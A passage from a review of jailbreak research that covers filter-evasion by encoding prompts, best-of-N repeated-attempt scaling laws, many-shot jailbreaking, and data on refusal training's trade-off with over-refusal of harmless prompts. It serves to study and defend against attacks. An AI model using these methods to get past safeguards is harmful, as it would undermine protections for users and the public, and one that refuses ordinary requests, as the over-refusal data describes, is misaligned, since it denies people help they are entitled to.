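A developer also can't use the theorem to work out how big a filter to build. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the model a running time of t and the filter a running time of t^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. If the model uses 10¹⁵ operations on a response, an ε of 0.5 allows the filter about 30 million, while an ε of 0.9 allows it about 30 trillion, a thirtieth of the model's total. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. That claim is much stronger than the theorem, which is about worst-case computation per prompt, not a company's budget.

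In a small experiment, they also tested two open filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers encoded the same prompts in simple ways, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. This fits the idea that a filter misses what it can't decode. But for a jailbreak to succeed, the model must also decode the request and answer it.

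These proofs don't directly limit fine-tuning. The filter fails because it has less time than the model, whereas a model that has decoded a hidden request can read it and refuse. The model in the proof obeys only because the researchers defined it that way, and the proof doesn't rule out further training that teaches it to refuse. If the 2025 title is right that judgement can't be separated from intelligence, that is a reason to train the model itself.

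Current refusal training does not always do this job. In a follow-up study, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got several commercial chatbots to answer disguised requests. Quanta Magazine describes this as a failure of filters, while Ball and colleagues describe it as a failure of the safety mechanisms inside the models. Under either description, the models decoded the requests and answered them, so their refusal training failed too.

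### Exact safety and exact usefulness

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for a conflict inside the model. They treat a prompt as the list of numbers the network receives, which can change by tiny amounts. Some changes affect how the model interprets the request's harmful meaning, and others don't. Ideally, the decision to refuse would depend only on that meaning. A refusal-escape direction is a small change that preserves the harmful meaning but makes the model more likely to answer.

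For example, suppose a model's inclination to refuse is 3 × harm + 0.5 × formality. Lowering the formality by 1 lowers the inclination by 0.5, although the request is just as harmful. Formality is therefore an escape direction, and training can remove it only by reducing its coefficient from 0.5 to exactly zero. In a real network, the coefficient would have to be zero for every prompt in a whole region of harmful prompts.

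The paper traces escape directions to different parts of the network, including some that training can't freely adjust, such as the steps that rescale numbers between layers. The researchers therefore assume that the more flexible parts, the attention and feed-forward layers, have to cancel the contributions from these less adjustable parts. But the attention and feed-forward layers also produce the model's answers to harmless prompts. The theorem states that if cancelling exactly on harmful prompts and behaving exactly as intended on harmless ones require different functions, no single set of weights can do both.

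The proof assumes that the relevant functions are real-analytic, meaning that they equal a power series near every point. If two such functions agree on a small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. For example, a polynomial that is zero for every x between 0 and 1 is zero everywhere, so it can't also equal 1 for every x between 5 and 6. In the same way, an exact requirement on harmful prompts determines what the layers do on harmless ones.

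This argument fails if the requirements are only approximate. The function 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 3))) is also real-analytic, and it is within three billionths of 0 for every x up to 1 and within three billionths of 1 for every x from 5 up. It meets neither requirement exactly, but the error is too small to matter in practice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may be enough in practice to suppress escape directions below some threshold, and they leave the size of the resulting trade-off to future work. They also don't prove that the two requirements differ in every model.

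Whether approximate suppression is good enough depends on how far an attacker can move the prompt. The paper's definitions imply that the total change in the model's inclination to answer is at most the strength of the escape directions times the length of the path. If the strength never exceeds 0.01 per unit of distance, and the model answers only once its inclination has risen by 5, the attacker has to move the prompt at least 500 units. A limit on prompt length would probably keep the attacker from reaching some prompts. But suppression is difficult because it has to hold along every path an attacker might take, including through prompts unlike any in the training data.

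The theorem also doesn't guarantee a jailbreak, because an escape direction is a change to a list of numbers, and there may be no text that produces it. The theorem doesn't cover every network design either. Some models send different prompts through different sub-networks, and the smoothness assumption holds only where that routing stays the same. A model that routed harmful and harmless prompts differently could avoid the conflict.

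In experiments on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers gradually blended refused prompts into versions that had succeeded as jailbreaks. In many cases, the model gave a harmful answer within the first 5% of the transition, and escape directions accounted for most of the shift towards answering. However, the researchers represented harmful meaning by a single direction out of many thousands, derived from the model's own refusal behaviour. With so little counted as meaning, almost any change would count as an escape direction. They call for independent measures of meaning and for tests of whether suppressing these directions reduces jailbreaks.

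### A model that refuses everything

No prompt can jailbreak a program that refuses every message, so the claim that every language model can be jailbroken is false unless it comes with conditions. Any valid proof must assume something that rules this program out.

In their impossibility proof, Wolf and colleagues assume that the model has a persistent bad component. Su and colleagues assume that the model still gives meaningful responses and that these still include harmful ones. Both proofs therefore assume from the start that the model has harmful behaviour. Neither shows that a model must retain this behaviour to be useful, which is what a developer would want to know.

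A theorem about useful models would have to derive vulnerability to jailbreaks from usefulness. Its definition of usefulness can't be too weak, because a program that gives 1,000 checked answers to 1,000 approved questions and refuses everything else is of some use but can't be jailbroken. The theorem would have to require help with requests that nobody listed in advance, and it should tolerate some errors, for example by requiring the model to answer only 95% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues require useful behaviour on harmless prompts, but they allow no errors.

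The theorem would also need a reason why the model can't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. In the main theorem of Ball and colleagues, the reason is that the filter lacks the time to solve the puzzle. The equivalent for a model would be a request that it can carry out but can't recognise as harmful. This is clearest when the harm depends on something outside the prompt. A pharmacist and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in the same words, and a model that sees only those words has to treat them alike. An over-refusal ceiling is unavoidable for such requests, but this argument doesn't extend to requests whose wording reveals the harm.

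## How attack success grows with more attempts and longer prompts

A proof that some jailbreak exists doesn't show how long an attacker will take to find one. In the common claim that "any model will eventually give in", "eventually" can mean this afternoon, after $10 million of queries, or never.

### One request, many attempts

Suppose an attacker keeps trying to get an answer to one harmful request, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

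chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 50,000 attempts raise that chance above 99%. At one cent per attempt, 50,000 attempts cost $500.

If p is one in a billion, 10,000 attempts give the attacker a 1 in 100,000 chance. A 63% chance takes a billion attempts, or $10 million at the same price. A jailbreak still exists, so the existence ceiling holds, but finding it costs 100,000 times as much.

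If p is exactly zero, the formula gives zero for every N, and the attacker needs a different attack. A p of zero is rare for a model alone, because the model gives every text some probability, but it is possible for a system whose classifier blocks every prompt the attack produces.

However many attempts fail, the chance of success per attempt (p) could still be slightly above zero. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, report that when an attack broke none of 100 requests, the true share of such requests it would break could still have been as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to 100 failed attempts at one request. If p were 3.6%, the attacker would have a 97% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. Ten thousand failures would lower the upper limit on p to about 0.04%.

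The formula also requires the attempts to differ. Zhang and colleagues found that in part of their experiment they had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model with random sampling turned off, which was in effect a single attempt. They turned sampling on, reran the whole experiment, and now recommend that researchers count distinct responses.

Randomness in a safeguard also gives the attacker more chances. One defence in the study has the model judge a request and answer it in a single response, so each new attempt gets a new safety decision. The researchers recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, though they didn't measure how much delay or over-refusal this would cause.

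### Why a whole test set falls more slowly

An attack success rate covers a set of requests, some of which are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose the requests fall into four equal groups, with a p of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% respectively.

| Attempts per request | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Whole set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
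| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% | 91% |

Attack success within each group rises quickly once the number of attempts reaches about 1/p. But the groups reach that point one after another, so the average success rate rises slowly over the whole range.

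Real test sets often show a similar slow rise. Researchers have found that it roughly follows a power law:

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here the logarithm is natural, a sets the success rate of a single attempt, and b sets how fast that rate rises with more attempts. If a is 3 and b is 0.3, the attack succeeds on about 5% of requests with one attempt, 47% with 100 and 83% with 10,000. If every request had the same 5% chance per attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on more than 99% of them.

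Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when such a curve appears. They used data that Hughes and colleagues collected in 2024 by submitting random variations of 159 harmful requests to several models. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for one request implies, while the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

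They proved that, for large N, the average follows a power law if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and that the reverse is also true under mild conditions. This density means that the share of requests with a success probability below some small x is proportional to x^b. If b is 0.3, reducing x tenfold cuts that share by about half. With each tenfold increase in attempts, an attacker therefore breaks about half of the remaining requests.

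The table gives their fits for text attacks on models from 2024. The last three columns are success rates calculated from the fitted curves.

| Model | a | b | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 2.63 | 0.448 | 7.2% | 72% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.312 | 3.2% | 44% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.395 | 2.6% | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.64 | 0.492 | 2.6% | 69% | 96% |
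| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.303 | 0.2% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.256 | 0.2% | 14% | 55% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are about equally vulnerable to a single attempt, but attack success rises much faster with repeated attempts on GPT-4o mini. Claude Opus looks nearly three times as vulnerable as GPT-4o mini at one attempt but no more vulnerable at 10,000. A developer who trains against single attempts might therefore improve a, the resistance to one attempt, without improving b, the rate at which resistance falls with more attempts.

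The attack success rate against Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct did not follow the curve but rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the permitted 10,000 attempts, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average rise. The slower rise for the other models is good news for their developers, since it comes from requests that the models refuse very reliably.

The independence assumption is only approximately true of these data, because Hughes and colleagues made attempts in batches of 60 and stopped attempting a request after the first success. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a minor correction, but they suspect it explains why two methods of estimating b agreed less well here than on mathematics problems. They also suggest that power laws may be common partly because people build test sets with a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers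 like to publish neat curves.

The spread of difficulty also explains how a defence can look excellent on single attempts and still do poorly against repeated ones. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests against the open model Gemma 2 9B. Having the model judge its own input stopped 99.8% of attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. But the 20 or so attempts that got past the self-judging defence were spread over 12 requests. About 440 got past the classifier, but they fell on only 10 requests, so nearly all of them repeated an earlier success.

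### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Making 10,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict the result from 100. The obvious method is to use each request's share of successes as p in the formula for one request. This gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a p of zero, which predicts that the attack will never succeed on it, however many attempts are made.

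Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a distribution of p across all the requests. They use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large budgets this gives

share still unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fit and plays the role of b. If 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 10% should survive 1,000.

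The tests covered three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. Using data from 100 attempts, the fitted distribution predicted attack success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the obvious method. In one case, the attack succeeded on 93% of requests, while the fitted distribution had predicted 89% and the obvious method 77%.

Feng and colleagues also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but overtook it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other. The fitted numbers describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and the researchers warn that a different set of requests may change them.

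In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. Biroli's "trap model" borrows from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of varying depth. Each request has a basic level of safety, and each variation of the prompt adds a barrier of random height that a response must cross to become harmful. The model has five parameters, which are the average and spread of each of these two quantities and the correlation between them.

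If the attacker samples one response per variation, the growth in attack success depends only on how p varies across requests. In the trap model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under a power law, and the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts breaks about 7% of the remaining requests at an exponent of 0.1 and 75% at an exponent of 2.

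This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier fits. Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the attack broke most requests within the budget. These models may resemble Llama 3 8B, which also lacked the very hard requests that produce a power law. The exponent may not rise in the same way for a much better defended model.

Biroli also explains why measured curves can suddenly steepen at the end. A real test set is finite, so one of its requests is the hardest. Suppose there are 400 requests, and the hardest has a p of 1%. Once the attacker has almost certainly broken the other 399, the average failure rate is 0.99^N/400, which falls exponentially, by 63% with every further 100 attempts. This part of the curve reflects only one request, though on a graph it might look as if the model's defences had collapsed.

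A larger test set would probably contain harder requests and so delay the switch to exponential decline. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the requests, and the switch did come earlier in the smaller subsets. With all 400 requests, it came after about 100 attempts for one model under a lenient judge, and beyond 10,000 under a stricter one.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, attribute a similar change to adversarial text injected into the prompt, which they report turns slow polynomial growth in attack success into exponential growth. Biroli argues that a finite test set could explain such a change, but Biroli's experiments used random noise and random character changes, not injected text. They show that a finite test set can cause the effect, but not that it caused the one Halder and colleagues saw.

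When fitted to 100 variations per request, the trap model estimated the share of requests that survive up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another. However, the trap model's fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, so it didn't reduce the amount of sampling needed.

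### What the curves take for granted

Schaeffer, Feng, Biroli and their colleagues all use formulas that assume every request has a per-attempt success probability, p, above zero. The predicted success rate therefore approaches 100% as attempts increase, whatever the data. Under the stricter judging in Biroli's experiments, the attack never succeeded on up to 43 of the 400 requests. With enough attempts, it will succeed on those 43 if their p is tiny but above zero, but if p is zero, the success rate levels off at about 89%.

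*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of attack and instead describes success as a saturating exponential in the attacker's computing resources, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Over a limited range, a plateau can look much like a slow power law. For example, under the power law with a at 3 and b at 0.3, going from 100,000 attempts to a million raises the success rate only from 91% to 95%.

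Attackers can also learn from their failures, so their attempts can't be assumed to be independent. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured attacks that revise the prompt step by step. With one such attack on Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first step, and the yield had dropped sharply by the third. The study concludes that the models' deeper refusal behaviour is stable. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the requests varied in difficulty, because the easy ones would succeed first and leave the hard ones for later steps.

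Errors by the judge matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags one response in 10,000, the measured attack success rate after 10,000 attempts per request will be 63%. Biroli's two judges flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of responses as unsafe. When humans checked a sample, they agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The trap model fitted both judges' results well, so a good fit doesn't show that the curve measures real harm.

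The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a harmful answer. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with operationally useful details, the number of requests that succeeded within 100 attempts fell from 67 to 24 out of 100 on one model, and from 15 to 1 on another. Developers therefore can't use a curve fitted to vague answers to estimate how many attempts it takes to get usable instructions.

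### Prompts filled with examples

An attacker can also try to raise p. If a longer prompt raises it from one in a billion to one in 10,000, repeated attempts become a practical way to break the model. The best-studied method, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On requests for harmful help, the rate of harmful answers was still rising in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. They described the effect with a formula for the average of −log(probability of a particular harmful response), which is lower when the response is more likely:

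average of −log(probability) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples in the prompt, C sets the starting point, and α sets how fast the model's resistance falls as examples are added. (This α is unrelated to the one in the formula of Feng and colleagues.) When K is zero, the formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and its slope depends only on α. A positive K caps the typical probability of the harmful response, however many examples the attacker adds. The cap is about 90% if K is 0.1 and under 1% if K is 5.

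For example, suppose K is 0 and the attacker wants to lower the value to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%.

| What training does | C | α | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Doubles the starting point | 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Halves α | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| Reduces α to zero | 10 | 0 | No number is enough |

Raising C only delays success. Suppressing a behaviour has the same effect in the proof by Wolf and colleagues, but there the prompt length that guarantees success grows only with the logarithm of the suppression. A large enough delay may still protect a model that accepts only short prompts. Reducing α to zero, or raising K far enough, would stop the attack at every length.

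Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the starting point but did not lower α, which would have been more useful. They then trained specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples followed by harmless responses. When they tested with up to 30 examples, the starting point had again risen, but α was largely unchanged and K had not shifted noticeably. Combining the attack with another jailbreak lowered the starting point, which could undo the delay that training had produced.

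"Many-shot Jailbreaking" argues that more of the same training would not protect a model at every prompt length, but leaves open whether a different kind of training might. Larger models also learned faster from the examples in the prompt, as they do on harmless tasks, so a developer may not be able to remove the weakness without also damaging the model's useful ability to learn from examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of attack prompts ending in a proper response, ordinary conversations, and number sequences to continue. Half of the attack prompts marked the speakers with the model's standard tags, and the other half used imitation tags, which an attacker might use if the operator strips out the standard ones.

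The slope became roughly flat or turned slightly in the defender's favour on three of the four test sets, but remained downward on the fourth. The table shows the share of appropriate responses to the longest attacks that used the standard tags, averaged over two judges. These attacks contained 48 examples, or 28 in the third set.

| Test set | Same source as training data? | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
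| Harmful requests 1 | Yes | 55% | 98% |
| Harmful requests 2 | No | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests 3 | No | 78.5% | 96% |
| Insults to the user | Yes | 3.5% | 98.5% |

After this training, the model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless prompts worded to look harmful, and it refused harmful prompts at least as often as before. It also remained just as good at learning a new task from examples in the prompt, so the training had separated the useful ability from the harmful one, at least on that task. Its style got somewhat worse, and when the judges compared pairs of replies from long ordinary conversations, they more often preferred the original model's.

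Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation tags for the difference from the earlier result. They report that a model trained without the tags did not generalise beyond its training set. If they are right, α resisted training in 2024 partly because of gaps in the training data, and a training ceiling found with one dataset may disappear with another.

But the experiments also differ in whether they tested attacks longer than those used in training. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested on attacks with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 49 examples, or up to 65 for insults, and tested on attacks with at most 48. Two of their test sets came from new sources, but none had longer attacks than the training data. They may have taught the model to resist attacks of familiar lengths but not much longer ones.

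They used prompts of at most 8,192 tokens and acknowledge that the slope could turn downward again beyond that. On the set where it never flattened, they estimate that jailbreaks would begin to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Many current models accept longer prompts, so for those requests the training may only have increased the number of examples a jailbreak needs. To find out whether a flat slope lasts, researchers would need to train on short attacks and test on ones many times longer, as Anil and colleagues began to do.

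## What more refusal training buys and what it costs

Most studies that plot attack success against the number of attempts or the length of the prompt use a fixed model and vary only the attacker's effort. Other experiments train copies of a model on different amounts of safety data to measure the effect of more training. They test for a training ceiling, where more data stops reducing attack success, and for an over-refusal ceiling, where any further robustness makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

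### Early experiments

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an experiment in which Meta varied the amount of safety data used to train its chat models. Meta trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. It then scored each model with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

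But the average can stay the same while the model refuses more harmless prompts. On ordinary prompts, false refusals rose from about 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they sounded dangerous, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. One of these prompts asked for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas crack", and the model refused because it mistook the name for that of a drug.

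In another example, a user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, then invited her out for a slice. The model trained on half of the safety data accepted. The one trained on all of it declined and objected to calling pineapple on pizza an "abomination". The refusal scored 0.04 for helpfulness and 0.70 for safety, while the acceptance scored 0.81 and 0.44. A reward model can therefore give a pointless refusal a higher safety score than a harmless reply. Meta took its average safety scores from a separate set of risky prompts, so this probably accounts for little of the overall rise.

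In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used much less data. They fine-tuned three open base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals that GPT-3.5 had written. Without the safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

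Safety training again made the model too cautious about harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. When the training data included 2,000 safety examples, only 9% of the total, this happened on more than half of 50 such prompts.

The form of the training examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same content phrased as instructions. Bianchi and colleagues expected that expert attackers would find jailbreaks, but they tested only direct requests, so the early flattening in their results applies only to those.

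### Where the returns flatten

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, did test jailbreaks. They started with four open models that already refused many harmful requests: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They collected jailbreak prompts that had worked on each model, then trained that model with DPO, pairing its unsafe response to each prompt with a safe one. The test prompts differed from the training prompts in topic and style of attack.

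Each model had between about 2,150 and 6,400 training examples, and training on all of them lowered its attack success rate by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three of the models got most of that reduction from the first 2,000 examples, while the smaller Qwen model kept improving at a roughly steady rate. The researchers estimate that the largest of these training runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

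The model family mattered more than the number of parameters. After training on 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the researchers found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain why. Adding more examples clearly helped, but a wider variety of topics or attack styles made little consistent difference.

To measure over-refusal, they used OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that sound toxic. The refusal rate stayed fairly stable for three of the four models. For the larger Llama model, which was also the safest, it rose sharply after 2,000 examples and passed 20% at close to 4,000.

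Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, adding data from other collections. With 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama model refused up to 35% of the OR-Bench prompts and up to 70% of a harder subset. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even at 100,000 examples, but its score on general benchmarks fell by around 10%. The smaller Llama model kept most of its score on those benchmarks but did significantly worse when it had to write out its answers. Written answers were scored by counting overlapping strings of words, so part of that loss could be a change of style.

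These results are weak evidence for a training ceiling, because attack success flattened in runs of at most about 6,400 examples, and for one model it didn't flatten at all. The much longer runs show that two models trained on the same amount of data can have very different levels of over-refusal.

### Training on the prompts a model fails

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, asked whether developers can get more from the same amount of data by choosing harder examples. They used two open models already trained to refuse, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). From WildJailbreak, a public collection, they took 5,000 prompts that disguise harmful requests, and they sampled 64 responses to each. Three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful, and a prompt's difficulty was the share of its responses judged harmful.

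The larger model never gave a harmful response to 2,607 of the prompts, and it gave only harmful responses to 5. The other 2,388 could serve as training data because the model sometimes gave harmful responses to them but also gave at least one safe response to imitate. The researchers ranked these prompts by difficulty and trained the model on the hardest half. For comparison, they trained other copies on a random half and on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts.

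They also made mixed versions, in which every harmful prompt alternated with a harmless one that used the same role-play and elaborate scenarios as the jailbreaks. For the harmless prompts, the target was the model's own answer. The table shows the results for the larger model.

| Training data | Attack success | Refusals, harmless but jailbreak-shaped (two test sets) | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
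| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4%, 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on attacks alone lowered the attack success rate by at least about three quarters, but the model had largely learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. It also refused about a third of plain harmless prompts. Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts raised refusals much less, so most of the over-refusal came from training on attacks.

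Mixing in harmless examples undid much of this damage but raised attack success by 3 to 5 percentage points. Training on the hardest prompts protected the model better than training on random ones, but it also led the model to refuse more harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes easier prompts, may teach the model to distinguish more finely between harmful and harmless requests.

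The smaller model showed the same pattern more strongly. Training on attacks alone cut attack success from 20.1% to about 1%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks from 14–22% to 90–94%. Mixing the attacks with other training data gave attack success of 3.4% or 6.8% and refusal of 52–72% of those harmless prompts. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless prompts alone also lowered attack success, to 11.8%, so the attack data can't be the only cause of the drop.

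The paper describes the mixed models as having a strictly better trade-off than the unmixed ones. But each mixed model has a higher attack success rate than its unmixed counterpart, so neither is better on both measures. On a second set of attacks, the larger model's success rate was 3.2% before any training, 2.9% after mixed training on the hardest half and 4.4% after mixed training on the random half. Mixing therefore lost nearly all of the benefit of training in the first case, and in the second it left the model more vulnerable to these attacks than before training.

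Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about mixing and recommend keeping safe requests out of the training data. The two studies used different training methods, and the kind of harmless prompt may also matter. Gupta and colleagues chose prompts that resembled the attacks, because plain harmless prompts don't require the model to distinguish a suspicious form from a harmful request.

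### The cost of each attack stopped

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose a service using the larger model receives a million requests, and 1,000 of them are disguised harmful requests like those in the test. The original model would answer 115 of these and the model trained on the hardest half would answer 21, so the training would prevent 94 harmful answers.

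The other 999,000 requests are harmless. If users word them plainly, the original model refuses 4.5% of them and the trained model 32.0%, which is about 275,000 more refusals. The service turns away about 2,900 harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. In general,

extra harmless refusals per attack stopped = (rise in refusal rate ÷ fall in attack success rate) × harmless requests per harmful request

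The first factor is about 2.9 (27.5 ÷ 9.4) for this model and about 1.5 (9.8 ÷ 6.4) for the mixed version.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Extra refusals per attack stopped, hardest half | Extra refusals per attack stopped, hardest half, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 26 | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 290 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,900 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 15,000 |

For a developer who already has the mixed version, the number of added refusals per additional attack stopped matters more than the average. When 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, switching to the unmixed version stops another 30 attacks and adds about 177,000 refusals, or 5,900 for each attack stopped. That might be acceptable if the attacks could help someone build a weapon, but not if they only produce insults. Some attackers will rephrase the request and try again, so the switch probably stops fewer than 30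 attacks for good.

This result depends heavily on how often the model refuses harmless requests in real use. The harmless prompts in this test come from a safety dataset and may not resemble what most people ask. If the extra refusals affected only 0.05% of harmless requests, the highest rate Meta measured on ordinary prompts for Llama 2, there would be about 5 extra refusals for each attack stopped instead of 2,900.

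### Making refusals more precise

Over-refusal also depends on what the model learns to say when it refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim fine-tuned four open base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 to 2,048 safety examples. One version of the safety data contained only stock refusals, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help. Another contained only the reasons against the request, and a third contained both.

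The table shows the share of harmless but alarming prompts that each model refused, with the smallest and largest amounts of safety data.

| Model | Bare refusals | Refusals with reasons | Reasons only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 82% | 60% → 66% | 35% → 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% → 57% | 48% → 52% | 24% → 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% → 61% | 52% → 57% | 32% → 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% → 81% | 53% → 63% | 29% → 44% |

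The models complied with at most 6% of direct harmful requests with the smallest amount of training data and at most 4% with the largest. Eight times as much data therefore produced almost no measurable gain in safety, and with bare refusals it raised over-refusal by 12 to 28 percentage points. Over-refusal was much lower with training on reasons alone, but it still rose with more data in three of the four models.

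Kim and Kim think that fixed phrases lead a model to associate refusal with particular words. To test this, they returned to reasons-only data and added a refusal phrase only to the roughly 51 examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless prompts containing it that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for harmless prompts about killing or stealing changed by at most 2 points. Over-refusal also got worse when they added a polite opening unrelated to refusing to every safety response, which suggests that repetition itself is part of the problem.

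*Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B's false refusals fell steadily, without a loss of safety or general ability, as the researchers replaced more of the safety data with examples that include reflection on whether the request is safe.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, instead gave models more practice with difficult harmless requests. They used language models to generate about 16,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't. The training responses distinguish the harmless meaning of a prompt from any harmful one, help with the first and explain the concerns about the second. The researchers then fine-tuned base models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 of the new ones. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

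| Measure | General data only | With the new examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe responses to harmful requests, StrongREJECT | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests, SORRY-Bench | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Useful responses to harmless requests, OR-Bench (hard) | 44.6% | 64.7% |
| Useful responses to harmless requests, the researchers' own test | 57.4% | 98.8% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 52.2% | 54.0% |

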